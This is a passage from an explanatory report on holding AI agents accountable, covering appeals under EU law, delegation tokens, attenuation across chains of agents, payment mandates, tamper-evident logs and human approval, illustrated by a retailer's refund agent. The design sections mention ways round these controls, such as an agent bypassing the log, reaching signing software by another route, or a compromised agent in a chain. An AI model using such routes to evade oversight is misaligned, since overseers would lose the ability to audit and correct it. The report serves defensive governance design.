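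The reviewer should not belong to the team that made the decision or configured the agent. Abiri suggests a separate appeals unit inside the company, with a further appeal to an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. Reviewers also need the power to reverse the decision, access to the full record and permission to consider new evidence. A reviewer who sees only the data the agent used will probably repeat its mistake. A second copy of the same AI model probably will too, so it is a poor independent reviewer, even if it is useful for sorting incoming appeals.

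Reasons should connect the facts to a published rule and address the person's main points. "We reviewed your account and stand by our decision" gives the customer nothing to dispute. If the retailer tells her that three of her parcels arrived empty and gives the dates, she can look for proof that they weren't empty.

A remedy should put her back, as far as possible, where she would have been without the mistake. Reopening the account is not enough if she has also lost a discount or missed a delivery. The retailer must then also correct the system, because the same fault may have affected people who never complained. Abiri recommends a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rules the organisation changed as a result. Outsiders could then see whether appeals ever succeeded.

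### Objections, error reports and orders to stop

An organisation owes an answer to a person who objects to a decision about her own account. An error report is different because it can come from a source with no stake in the outcome, such as an employee, a researcher or a monitoring program. The organisation has a duty to investigate the report and fix the fault, even if it never sends a ruling in reply. The 97 emails that Knight Capital's staff ignored were error reports, and a customer's right to an explanation would not have prevented the loss. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act imposes a related duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, who must report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of it, and investigate the cause.

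An order to stop comes from the delegator or someone the delegator has authorised. An AI agent cannot owe a legal duty, so the organisation has to build the system to comply. If a manager orders the retailer's agent to stop closing accounts, the agent should also cancel closures that it has queued or passed to other agents. The retailer should also withdraw the agent's permission at the policy engine, in case it does not comply. Stopping halfway can cause further damage, for instance if the agent has cancelled an order but not yet refunded the customer. The stop procedure therefore needs instructions for completing or reversing unfinished work.

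A customer's objection can reasonably suspend the decision about her, but it should not stop the whole system, or anyone could shut down refunds by complaining. The retailer also needs a way for objections to lead to stop orders. If twenty people complain on one day about returns to the same warehouse, someone should treat the complaints as an error report and consider halting closures that rely on that warehouse's data.

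### The right to contest under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has contained a limited feedback duty since it took effect in 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains that this right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it.

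When an automated decision relies on the exception for consent or contracts, Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires the organisation to at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. Another article gives organisations one month to respond to a request, and up to two more months for complex cases.

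Article 22(3) does not require the reviewer to be independent or the organisation to correct its system. Guidance from EU regulators fills part of this gap. PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project, summarises the guidance as requiring a reviewer who has the authority and ability to change the decision and who assesses all the relevant data, including anything the person affected adds.

Because of the word "solely", a company can argue that Article 22 does not apply if an employee takes part in the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated decisions to suspend or remove drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that cooperated on the case, reports that the authority found no human involvement in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent suspensions for low customer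 ratings. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber will appeal and that the company maintains its policies include human reviews.

A French human rights association filed the drivers' complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 of them. A penalty six years later may deter other companies, but it comes too late for a driver who needed the account to pay the next month's rent. It is also uncertain whether Article 22 would protect the retailer's customer. A driver who loses an account loses income, but a shopper may only have to buy from someone else, and a court might not consider that a significant effect.

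The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of amendments to EU digital law, would rewrite Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the proposal would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. An early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop this change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, but must still reach a deal with the European Parliament.

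### The right to an explanation under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

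Unlike Article 22, this right still applies if a person made the final decision using the system's output. A rejected loan applicant could ask what part a credit score played even if a bank employee signed the refusal. But Article 86 gives no right to a review or a correction, so the applicant would have to use the explanation to challenge the refusal under another law. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary retail refunds, so Article 86 would not help the customer with the closed account.

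### The Platform Work Directive

The most complete feedback duty in EU law protects people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, is best known for presuming that these people are employees if the platform directs and controls their work, but its chapter on algorithmic management also covers the self-employed. That chapter applies to automated systems that "take or support" significant decisions, so a platform cannot escape most of the chapter's duties by having an employee approve the software's recommendation.

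Article 10(5) requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. According to the preamble, restricting an account means any limit on the person's ability to work through it, such as reducing access to assignments. A platform therefore cannot avoid the rule by leaving an account open but offering the worker no assignments.

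The Directive does not specify how closely the person must examine the case. It requires platforms to employ enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and these staff must have the training and authority to override decisions. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. But the Directive does not explicitly require whoever decides on a suspension to have the same training and protection. A tired employee who approves hundreds of suspensions a day might satisfy Article 10(5), unless national law demands more.

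Workers have a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports. The platform must provide the explanation, orally or in writing, without undue delay and name a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons. For the most serious decisions, including account suspensions and refusals to pay for completed work, the platform must provide written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, even if the worker doesn't ask for them.

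A worker can then request a review, and the platform must send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which can include changing the automated system or no longer using it.

The deadline for correcting a decision can pass before the deadline for replying to a request for review. The platform has two weeks from the request to reply, but only two weeks from the adoption of the original decision to correct it. If a platform suspends a driver on March 1 and the driver requests a review on March 5, the correction is due by March 15 and the reply by March 19. National laws could fix this by requiring the correction as soon as the review finds an infringement, with compensation for the delay.

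Several other provisions make it easier for workers to use these rights:

- Platforms must tell workers in advance which main factors their systems use and how much weight each one has.
- Every two years, platforms must evaluate the effects of individual automated decisions, with workers' representatives taking part.
- Representatives can request a review for a worker where national law allows it, and workers must have a private channel for contacting them and each other.
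- Courts can order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information.
- Platforms may not punish workers for complaining. If a dismissed worker shows facts that suggest retaliation, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason.

Data protection authorities enforce the chapter's data protection rules and can impose fines of up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

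The main weakness is that the internal review may not be independent, because the Directive does not prevent the person who suspended a driver from also reviewing the suspension. The worker must have access to impartial dispute resolution, but that is a further step. The rights to an explanation and review also exclude people who count as business users under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own complaint procedure. This could exclude some of the self-employed workers the chapter is meant to protect.

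A directive generally takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by December 2, 2026. Only four of the 27 met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the Directive (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). A day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had counted only three, without Lithuania, and found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law.

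On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine states that are late. Until a late state adopts the rules, workers there generally cannot enforce the Directive against a private platform and have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law. The delays also mean there is almost no evidence yet on whether the Directive's feedback duty works.

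### The burden on the person harmed

Critics point out that appeals give the most work to the person already harmed. She has to notice the mistake, find the form and collect evidence, often without the account or income she is trying to recover. Many people with good grounds will give up, and others may be afraid to start. Simet and Bacciarelli cite Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, in which drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Someone with that fear is unlikely to accuse the platform of a mistake.

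The Directive reduces the burden by requiring that reasons be given without a request, allowing representatives to act and banning retaliation. An organisation can reduce it further by suspending the decision during the review and producing its own evidence first. The retailer already has the delivery scans, so it should not ask the customer to prove what the scans show.

These measures help only people who complain, so the objection holds against any scheme that relies on complaints alone to find mistakes. How many people appeal is an empirical question, but even a low rate would not make the duty useless if each successful appeal led the organisation to look for similar cases. The retailer should also check a random sample of unchallenged closures, because customers with time and confidence are more likely to complain.

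### Explaining the decisions of opaque models

A reviewer may be unable to explain why a model with billions of parameters flagged one customer and not another. Abiri distinguishes this opacity, which comes from complexity, from the opacity companies create by keeping their data and methods secret. A law that requires a company to show a reviewer its data and methods would not make a complex model simpler. Where explaining each output is infeasible, Abiri proposes that the organisation instead publish the principles the system follows, send short letters of reasons for serious decisions and offer a predictable way to have a decision reconsidered.

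Letters and principles are adequate substitutes only if someone can test the decision against them. The reviewer can do this without reconstructing the model's calculation, by checking whether the facts justify closing the account under the retailer's published rules. If they do, she can uphold the closure on those grounds, provided the customer gets a chance to answer any new ones. If the only ground is that the model produced a high fraud score, she should reopen the account.

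The EU's Court of Justice took a similarly practical view of explanation in a 2025 case about an Austrian woman. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she had to be able to understand how the system used her data, so giving her a complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed with different data.

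Under this approach, the retailer would have to leave some fraudulent accounts open, because a model may detect real fraud from a combination of small signals that no reviewer could state as a reason. Detailed explanations can also teach fraudsters what to avoid. The retailer could accept these losses for account closures and still use unexplained scores for milder steps, such as asking for a photograph of the returned goods.

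### A feedback duty for the closed account

The retailer could adopt the following rules for account closures. The periods and numbers are illustrative.

1. **Who may object:** The account holder, anyone else who loses money or access because of the closure, and a representative that either of them chooses.
2. **Notice:** By the time it closes an account, the retailer sends an email that identifies the decision as an AI agent's, gives the rule and facts behind it, and includes a reference number. The link for objections works without logging in.
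3. **Protection during the review:** The retailer delivers orders that the customer has already paid for and preserves any store credit. It may withhold new refunds.
4. **Deadline:** The retailer answers within seven days. If it is late, it reopens the account until it has decided.
5. **Reviewer:** An employee outside the fraud team reviews the full record and any new evidence, and can reopen the account without anyone's approval. A customer who loses can appeal to an outside ombudsman whose decision binds the retailer.
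6. **Reasons:** The reply addresses each significant point in the objection and states which evidence the reviewer accepted or rejected.
7. **Remedy:** After a mistaken closure, the retailer restores the account, removes the fraud flag from its records and pays for losses such as an expired discount.
8. **Correction of the system:** Within 14 days of reversing a closure, the retailer identifies the cause and checks every closure from the previous 90 days that could share it. After three reversals with the same cause in a week, it suspends the agent's permission to close accounts until it has fixed the fault.

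The limit of 20 closures a day makes this procedure manageable. If every customer objected and each review took 30 minutes, the reviews would take ten hours a day, or 70 hours a week, which is about two full-time jobs. Without a limit, a fault that closed 2,000 accounts in a day could require 1,000 hours of reviews, and the retailer would miss its deadline for most of them. Refused refunds are far more common than closures and usually matter less, so they would need a lighter procedure.

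Suppose the agent closes the customer's account on a Monday because the warehouse has no record of two parcels she claims to have returned. On Wednesday she objects and attaches the courier's receipts. The reviewer finds that a warehouse scanner failed for two days, reopens the account on Friday and replaces an expired discount. The retailer then finds eleven other closures that relied on the same scanner, nine of them affecting customers who never objected. It can find these closures only if it has recorded the evidence the agent used for each one.

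## The case for tracing every action to the person who authorised it

In the retailer example, the reviewer could link eleven other closures to a broken scanner because the retailer had recorded the evidence behind each one. That evidence does not show who should answer for the closures. A manager who had allowed the agent to close accounts based on warehouse data alone would need to defend that policy. If instead another agent had passed on an instruction that no manager approved, the retailer would need to repair a security fault.

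Tracing an AI agent's action to the person who authorised it matters more when the parties dispute whose agent acted. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* lists as a threat an owner who denies responsibility for what an agent did, and when two companies' agents deal with each other, each company can blame the other's agent. Advocates of auditable delegation go further, arguing that a forum cannot hold anyone to account for an action unless outsiders can verify that an AI agent took it, for whom it acted and what permission it had. That claim is too broad, because a court can hold a company liable for a wrongful closure without knowing which employee set up the agent.

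### Authenticated delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to check these facts. A service that an agent contacts should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the specific action. The proposal extends two widely used internet standards. With OAuth 2.0, a person can let a calendar app read their flight bookings without giving it their airline password. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the person is.

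The person first logs in with an identity provider, a service that confirms users' identities, and registers the agent there. Three tokens then describe the arrangement. An ID token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. A delegation token, which the person signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A service that trusts the identity provider can therefore verify all three tokens before it lets the agent in.

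South and colleagues give an example of why a token should list the agent's limitations. A doctor's AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal treats it as able to use everything the doctor can. The agent cannot process video, so it bases a diagnosis on the text records alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If a token had told the portal about this limitation, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

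Identifying an agent is harder than identifying a person, because an operator can run thousands of identical copies of an agent and can replace the model behind an identifier without changing the identifier. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes tying each identity to a fingerprint of the model and a profile of its normal behaviour, so that a service could detect when the model had been replaced.

### Acting as a user and acting for one

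Many agents now use a person's own login, so a service cannot tell the agent from the person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends replacing this impersonation with "on-behalf-of" access, in which the agent proves what the person has delegated to it and remains identifiable as a separate party.

Suppose Maria Ortiz, the retailer's fraud manager, sets the refund agent to work. If it uses her login, the account system records that Maria Ortiz closed account 4417, and an investigator cannot tell whether she did it herself. With on-behalf-of access, the agent would present a token like this one:

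| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Delegator | Maria Ortiz, fraud manager |
| Agent | Refund agent, copy 7, version 4.2 |
| Purpose | Deciding refund claims and stopping abuse |
| Permitted actions | Read orders and delivery scans; pay refunds of up to $100; close accounts |
| Limit | 20 closures a day |
| Valid at | The retailer's order, payment and account systems |
| Valid from and until | Monday, 08:00 to 18:00 |
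| Further grants | Two at most, each no wider than the one before |
| Status | An address for checking that Maria has not withdrawn the token |
| Signature | Maria's |

The account system can now record that copy 7 of the refund agent closed the account on Maria's behalf. The token proves that someone used Maria's key, so she could still claim that a thief took it, but she would have to explain why she did not report the loss.

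Agents that operate a web browser are hard to fit into this scheme. South points out that they click the same buttons as a person, so they bypass the controls that services place on their programming interfaces. Agents that serve a whole team are also hard to fit, because it may be unclear whose authority the agent should use in a group chat whose members have different permissions. South found no widely used protocol for such cases.

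### Scope, expiry and revocation

A token's scope is the set of things it permits. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as the folders an agent may open. They recommend building on resource limits because software can list resources and check them exactly, whereas tasks are often open-ended. A person could still write the limits in ordinary language. In one example, a user writes that an agent may work in one project's folders but not in any financial folders. An AI model converts this instruction into a formal rule, which the user corrects and approves before it takes effect.

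An expiry time limits how long a stolen or forgotten token can be used. Revocation lets the delegator end a permission sooner, for example because Maria has left the company. A valid signature shows only that the token was genuine when Maria issued it, so the service also has to check the token's current status or consult a recent signed list of revoked tokens.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a design paper by executives of the identity and payments company ChainIT, sets a maximum age for such a list. The maximum is the smaller of two limits, one set by the risk of the action and the other by the organisation's policy. If those limits are 60 and 30 minutes, a service can rely on a list signed at 14:00 until 14:30. If Maria withdraws her permission at 14:05, the agent could keep closing accounts for up to 25 minutes. For high-risk actions, the paper requires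 a live check instead, which removes most of the delay but stops the agent whenever the checking service is down.

### Types of delegation

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, describe six types of delegation, which a delegator can combine:

- **Full:** The agent may do anything the delegator may. Ibrahim and Li equate this with impersonation.
- **Scoped:** The agent receives only some of the delegator's actions or resources.
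- **Conditional:** The permission holds only in certain circumstances, such as while the agent runs inside the company's network.
- **Depth-bounded:** A number, K, limits how many further times agents may pass the authority on. If K is 0, the agent must do the work itself.
- **Temporal:** The permission starts or ends at a set time.
- **Group:** Several people must agree, for example two out of three managers.

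Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents are fixed once someone issues it, while the circumstances that justified it may change. Their alternative keeps an up-to-date record of who has delegated what to whom, and recalculates the agent's authority at each request. An agent can open a document only if a chain of delegation leads to it from a person who may open that document. The agent must also have an active session in the part of the organisation the document belongs to. In their example, a user delegates to an agent for one hour to read an engineering folder. The agent loses access when the hour ends or when someone removes its session, and it would also lose access if the user did.

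A live map suits a single company better than a group of companies that do not trust each other, because Ibrahim and Li assume one central system that every agent can reach. A signed token is easier to pass from one company to another. Their map can also take facts from tokens, so an organisation can use both.

### A chain of three agents

An agent that passes work to another agent also grants it authority. Attenuation is the rule that each new grant may narrow that authority but never widen it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend this rule so that an attacker who takes over an agent at the end of a chain gains only that agent's limited authority.

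Suppose the refund agent asks a fraud agent to examine suspicious claims, and the fraud agent asks an accounts agent to close the accounts.

| Grant | Permitted actions | Closures | Ends at | Further grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria to refund agent | Read orders and delivery scans; pay refunds of up to $100; close accounts | 20 | 18:00 | 2 |
| Refund agent to fraud agent | Read orders and delivery scans; close accounts | 5 | 15:00 | 1 |
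| Fraud agent to accounts agent | Close accounts | 3 | 14:30 | 0 |

The accounts agent may close up to three accounts before 14:30. It may not pay refunds, read orders, or hand the job to another agent. Maria's original grant covered refunds, but the refund agent did not pass that permission on.

When the accounts agent asks to close account 4417, it presents all three grants. The account system, acting as the verifier, checks the first one for Maria's signature and looks up whether her job allows her to delegate closures. It then checks that the refund agent, which Maria's grant names, signed the grant to the fraud agent, and that this grant allows no action, number or time beyond what Maria's grant allows. It checks the fraud agent's grant to the accounts agent against the one above it in the same way. The accounts agent must also prove that it holds the key tied to its identity, so that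 another program cannot use a copied token. The account system also confirms that nobody has withdrawn any of the grants. If Maria withdraws hers at 14:00, the two below it become invalid as well.

Permissions limited by number or time are easy to compare, but others have no obvious order. Permission to edit one budget report is neither wider nor narrower than permission to read every document in the finance department. Ibrahim and Li accept that each field of work must define its own ordering, so the organisation has to decide in advance which permissions count as narrower than others.

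Attenuation also does not limit the total number of actions. The fraud agent could give two helpers permission for five closures each. Neither grant would exceed the agent's own, but together the helpers could close ten accounts. The account system therefore needs one running count of all closures made under the original grant, including those by helpers. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent may be competent to use a permission without being able to judge which other agents should have it. They suggest separate rules on what an agent may pass on, and an outside check before it does so.

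### Signed reports and the agent in the middle

The grants show what each agent was allowed to do, but someone must also find out what it did, which is difficult when the work passes through several companies. Tomašev and colleagues consider a chain in which agent A delegates a task to B, and B delegates part of it to C. A may have no contract with C and no access to its systems, and B may not want to reveal its supplier to its client. They therefore propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report, which might record that C completed a subtask with a quality score of 0.87 and used five hours of processing time. A would check B's own work and then whether B had properly verified C's.

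B's signature proves that B made the report, but the report may be wrong. B may have checked C's work badly or accepted false information from C. B also has a reason to hide C's failures, because under this scheme B is responsible to A for everything it passed on. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent body certify B's monitoring. This gives A some grounds for trust, but a certified process can still miss errors, and the risk of an error grows with the length of the chain. If each of three successive reports has a 95% chance of being accurate, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are accurate is about 86%.

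Direct evidence reduces this dependence. The retailer could require the delivery company to sign each scan, so that B would forward the scan itself instead of a summary. Tomašev and colleagues also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let C show, without revealing the data, that it ran an agreed program correctly. Such a proof would not have helped the retailer's customer, because the program could have run correctly on records from a warehouse scanner that had failed.

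Responsibility passes back along the same chain, since A can claim against B and B against C. To keep it from disappearing in very long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person at the top for fresh authority. An AI agent cannot pay damages, so it can accept liability only if a company behind it has agreed to pay. Claims also follow contracts, and the customer whose account was closed has a contract only with the retailer.

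### Payment mandates and single-use authority

Payments have attracted some of the most detailed designs, because an agent that can spend money can lose it quickly. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as Blackburn and colleagues describe it, a user authorises a transaction by signing a mandate tied to its contents. An agent with a mandate for a $60 pair of shoes from one shop cannot use it to buy a $90 pair or to buy from another shop. They also cite a proposal to make these mandates single-use, since someone could otherwise present a valid one again.

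One proposed design separates an agent's general authority from its permission to make one payment. The agent proposes a payment but never holds the bank credentials. The system computes a digest, a short code derived from the payer, payee, amount, currency and other details, which changes if any of them changes. It checks the proposal against the agent's grant, the company's policy and current evidence about the payee, and reserves the money. After these steps, it issues a credential that works only for that payment and expires within seconds or minutes. The software connected to the bank recomputes the digest from the actual instruction and uses up the credential if the two digests match.

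In the paper's main example, a finance director called Jane lets an agent pay approved cloud-service suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. Late in the month, with $5,000 left, the agent proposes two $4,000 payments at once. The system reserves $4,000 for one and refuses the other because only $1,000 remains. Reservations would also keep the retailer's 50 simultaneous refund requests within its daily total. They would work for the fraud agent's two helpers too, if the account system reserved closures the way this one reserves dollars.

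The agent then proposes paying $50,000 to a new supplier. Jane and a second approver must both approve the digest of that exact payment. If a fraudster changed the supplier's bank account after Jane had approved, the digest would change and her approval would no longer count. Their approval doesn't change the agent's standing limits, so the $5,000 maximum applies again to its next payment.

*Provable Authority* describes a company's own product and reports no tests of it. It is fairly open about what the design cannot prevent, including authorised people colluding or believing a false invoice, a trusted source supplying wrong data, and an attacker controlling a legitimate agent while it can still use its key. Banks do not generally accept this kind of credential, so the checks depend on extra software between the agent and the bank.

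*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar protocol, in which a buyer's agent and a seller's agent both sign the terms of a deal. Every request to sign passes through eight checks, including the size of the payment, the recipient and the remaining budget. Wang notes that the protection is void if the agent can reach the signing software by another route. Wang aims to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while stopping or referring no more than 5% of legitimate ones. Even a system that met both targets could let through one unauthorised payment in ten, so the owner would still need a cap on total spending.

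### How a tamper-evident log works

A company that keeps its own records can change them after a complaint. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by giving every entry a hash, a short value calculated from the entry and the previous hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same hash. In a simplified version, each hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the refund amount and dividing by 997. The chain starts from 100.

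| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 31 × 100 + 40 = 3,140 | 149 |
| 2 | $80 | 31 × 149 + 80 = 4,699 | 711 |
| 3 | $25 | 31 × 711 + 25 = 22,066 | 132 |

Suppose an employee later changes the second refund from $80 to $20. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 651 for that entry, which does not match the recorded 711. If the employee replaces 711 with 651, the third hash should be 266, which does not match the recorded 132. The employee could make the chain look consistent by recalculating every hash from the second onward. To catch this, the retailer must regularly give its latest hash to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. An auditor who already holds 132 would notice that the log now ends in 266. Entries made since the retailer last shared a hash could still be changed without detection.

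An auditor cannot tell from the log alone whether an entry was true when the retailer wrote it, or whether the log is complete. The warehouse's failed scanner produced a record of two missing parcels, and a hash chain would have preserved that error. If the agent closes an account through a route that bypasses the log, there is no entry, so every hash will still be correct. An auditor can find some omissions by comparing the log with records that other people hold. If the payment processor lists 1,200 refunds for a day and the log has 1,194, six are missing from the log.

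### A usable record of the account closure

Ibrahim and Li build their model around one question, which is why an agent may take a particular action on a particular resource for a particular user. A reviewer at the retailer has to answer that question and then decide whether the closure was right. For each closure, the record would need these fields:

- **Action:** The account, the time, and whether the closure succeeded, including any orders or store credit it affected.
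- **Agent:** The copy of the agent that acted, with the versions of its model, instructions and software.
- **Delegator:** The person who authorised the agent and the job that entitled that person to do so.
- **Chain of grants:** Every grant between that person and the agent, with its limits, expiry and status at the time.
- **Rule:** The version of the closure rule in force, and the decision of the policy engine that checked the request.
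- **Evidence:** Each fact the agent relied on, with its source and time, down to the individual warehouse scanner.
- **Grounds:** The reason the agent gave and any fraud score, marked as the model's output.
- **Notice:** The reference number and the time when the retailer informed the customer.
- **Later events:** Any objection, the reviewer's name and decision, and any correction, added as new entries that leave the original unchanged.
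- **Integrity:** The hash of the previous entry.

The evidence field has to be searchable so a reviewer can find every closure that relied on the same scanner. The chain of grants has to show what was in force when the agent acted, since Maria may have changed the limits by the time anyone complains. Blackburn and colleagues handle this by recording each change or withdrawal as a new linked entry instead of editing the grant, so an auditor can reconstruct the agent's authority at any past moment.

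### Logging duties in the AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. Article 12 will require these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use. Article 19 will require the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system. Other laws can change this period.

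Article 12 specifies the minimum contents of logs only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the three articles do not expressly require a record of who authorised an action or how authority passed between agents. An employer's log could record every rejection by a recruitment system but not the manager who set the threshold. The articles also give a rejected applicant no right to see the log. If she sues after eight months, the employer may already have lawfully deleted it, unless another law required keeping it longer.

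These duties, like the right to an explanation in Article 86, would not cover the retailer's refund agent. The retailer would keep its closure records only if it chose to, or if a contract or another law required it to.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how to identify AI agents and control their access. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In it, NIST asks companies and researchers how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, how to make its logs tamper-proof, and how to trace its actions to a person's authorisation. Comments closed on April 2. NIST plans to produce a practical guide with examples built in its laboratories from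 commercial technology.

The project would initially cover agents that organisations run on their own systems, such as assistants for staff or agents that write and release software. It would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, including those acting for the retailer's customers, which are among the hardest for the retailer to trace.

NIST has since published two blog posts on the subject. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that AI agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) followed on October 27 with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. According to Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, the guidelines cover how government agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify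 and revoke tokens. The guidelines are general, but the concept paper lists them among those NIST would apply to agents.

Government practice is also at an early stage. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for establishing AI agents' identities across its agencies.

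### Privacy and workplace surveillance

A system that traces every action to a person also collects a lot of information about that person. If the shops, banks and clinics that a person's agent contacts all check the agent's token with the same identity provider, the provider can build a detailed picture of that person's life. Requiring a verified name behind every agent would also end anonymous use of many services.

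To protect privacy, South and colleagues propose selective disclosure, in which a person or agent reveals only the facts a service needs. A shop might learn that an agent acts for a real person and may spend up to $100, without learning the person's name. They also suggest separate credentials for work and private life, so that services can refuse an agent that tries to use information from one in the other. These measures reduce what each service learns, but accountability requires that someone can identify the delegator after serious harm. A reasonable compromise is to give services a pseudonym and let the identity provider reveal the name only under a court order.

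Permanent logs can also conflict with the right to have personal data erased, which the GDPR grants in certain circumstances. The retailer can keep customers' details in a separate database and put only a hash of them in the log. It should add a random number to the details before hashing them, or an outsider could guess common names and addresses until one matched. When the retailer later deletes the details and the random number, the chain remains intact, but the hash is practically useless for identifying the customer.

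Workplace surveillance is a harder objection to answer. A log that connects employees to everything their agents do would show a manager when each person worked, how quickly, and with how many mistakes. Booth and colleagues' concept paper also includes tracking users' prompts, which may contain half-formed ideas or complaints about a boss. An employer could also use the record to blame the junior employee whose name is on a grant of authority, even when managers had decided what the agent should do.

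Some of this is avoidable. An investigator trying to find out who authorised a closure needs the grant and a record of the agent's actions, but rarely needs every prompt. South and colleagues observe that simple tasks such as searching the web need no special authorisation, so an employer has little reason to trace them to anyone. If a manager orders an employee to set up an agent, the grant should name the manager as the delegator. Article 26 of the AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but informing them does not limit what the employer does with the logs.

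Employees would have no way of checking an employer's promise not to use the logs to assess performance. A stronger safeguard is to encrypt the names in the logs and split the key between the employer and a staff representative, so that neither can read them alone. At the retailer, a reviewer handling a complaint would then see the rule, the evidence and the delegator's job title. The reviewer would see Maria's name only if the retailer and the staff representative agreed that the case required it, or if a court ordered them to reveal it.

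## The case for human approval and for decisions kept with people

The oldest safeguard for a serious decision is to have a person approve it first. If the retailer had required approval, an employee would have looked at account 4417 before the agent closed it. She might have wondered why two parcels went missing at the same warehouse, called the warehouse and learned about the failed scanner. None of the retailer's other safeguards would have prevented the mistake.

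The strongest form of the proposal would require a person who understands a consequential act to approve it before it takes effect, and would bar AI systems from making some decisions, however accurate they are. Rules cover only the situations their authors foresaw, but a person can notice that something is odd, and a forum can ask her for her reasons.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. The example supports approval by people who have a second source of evidence. An officer who saw only the faulty display would have had little reason to doubt it, just as an employee who sees only the warehouse's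 records has little reason to doubt them.

### Degrees of involvement

IMDA distinguishes four degrees of human involvement, drawing on a scheme by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*.

| Degree | What the person does | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | Reviews each action before it happens | Approves every refund and closure |
| Approve significant steps | Approves important actions and can pause the agent or take over at any time | Approves closures and refunds above $50, and can step in on the rest |
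| Approve critical steps | Responds only when the agent reaches a critical action or gets stuck | Approves closures only |
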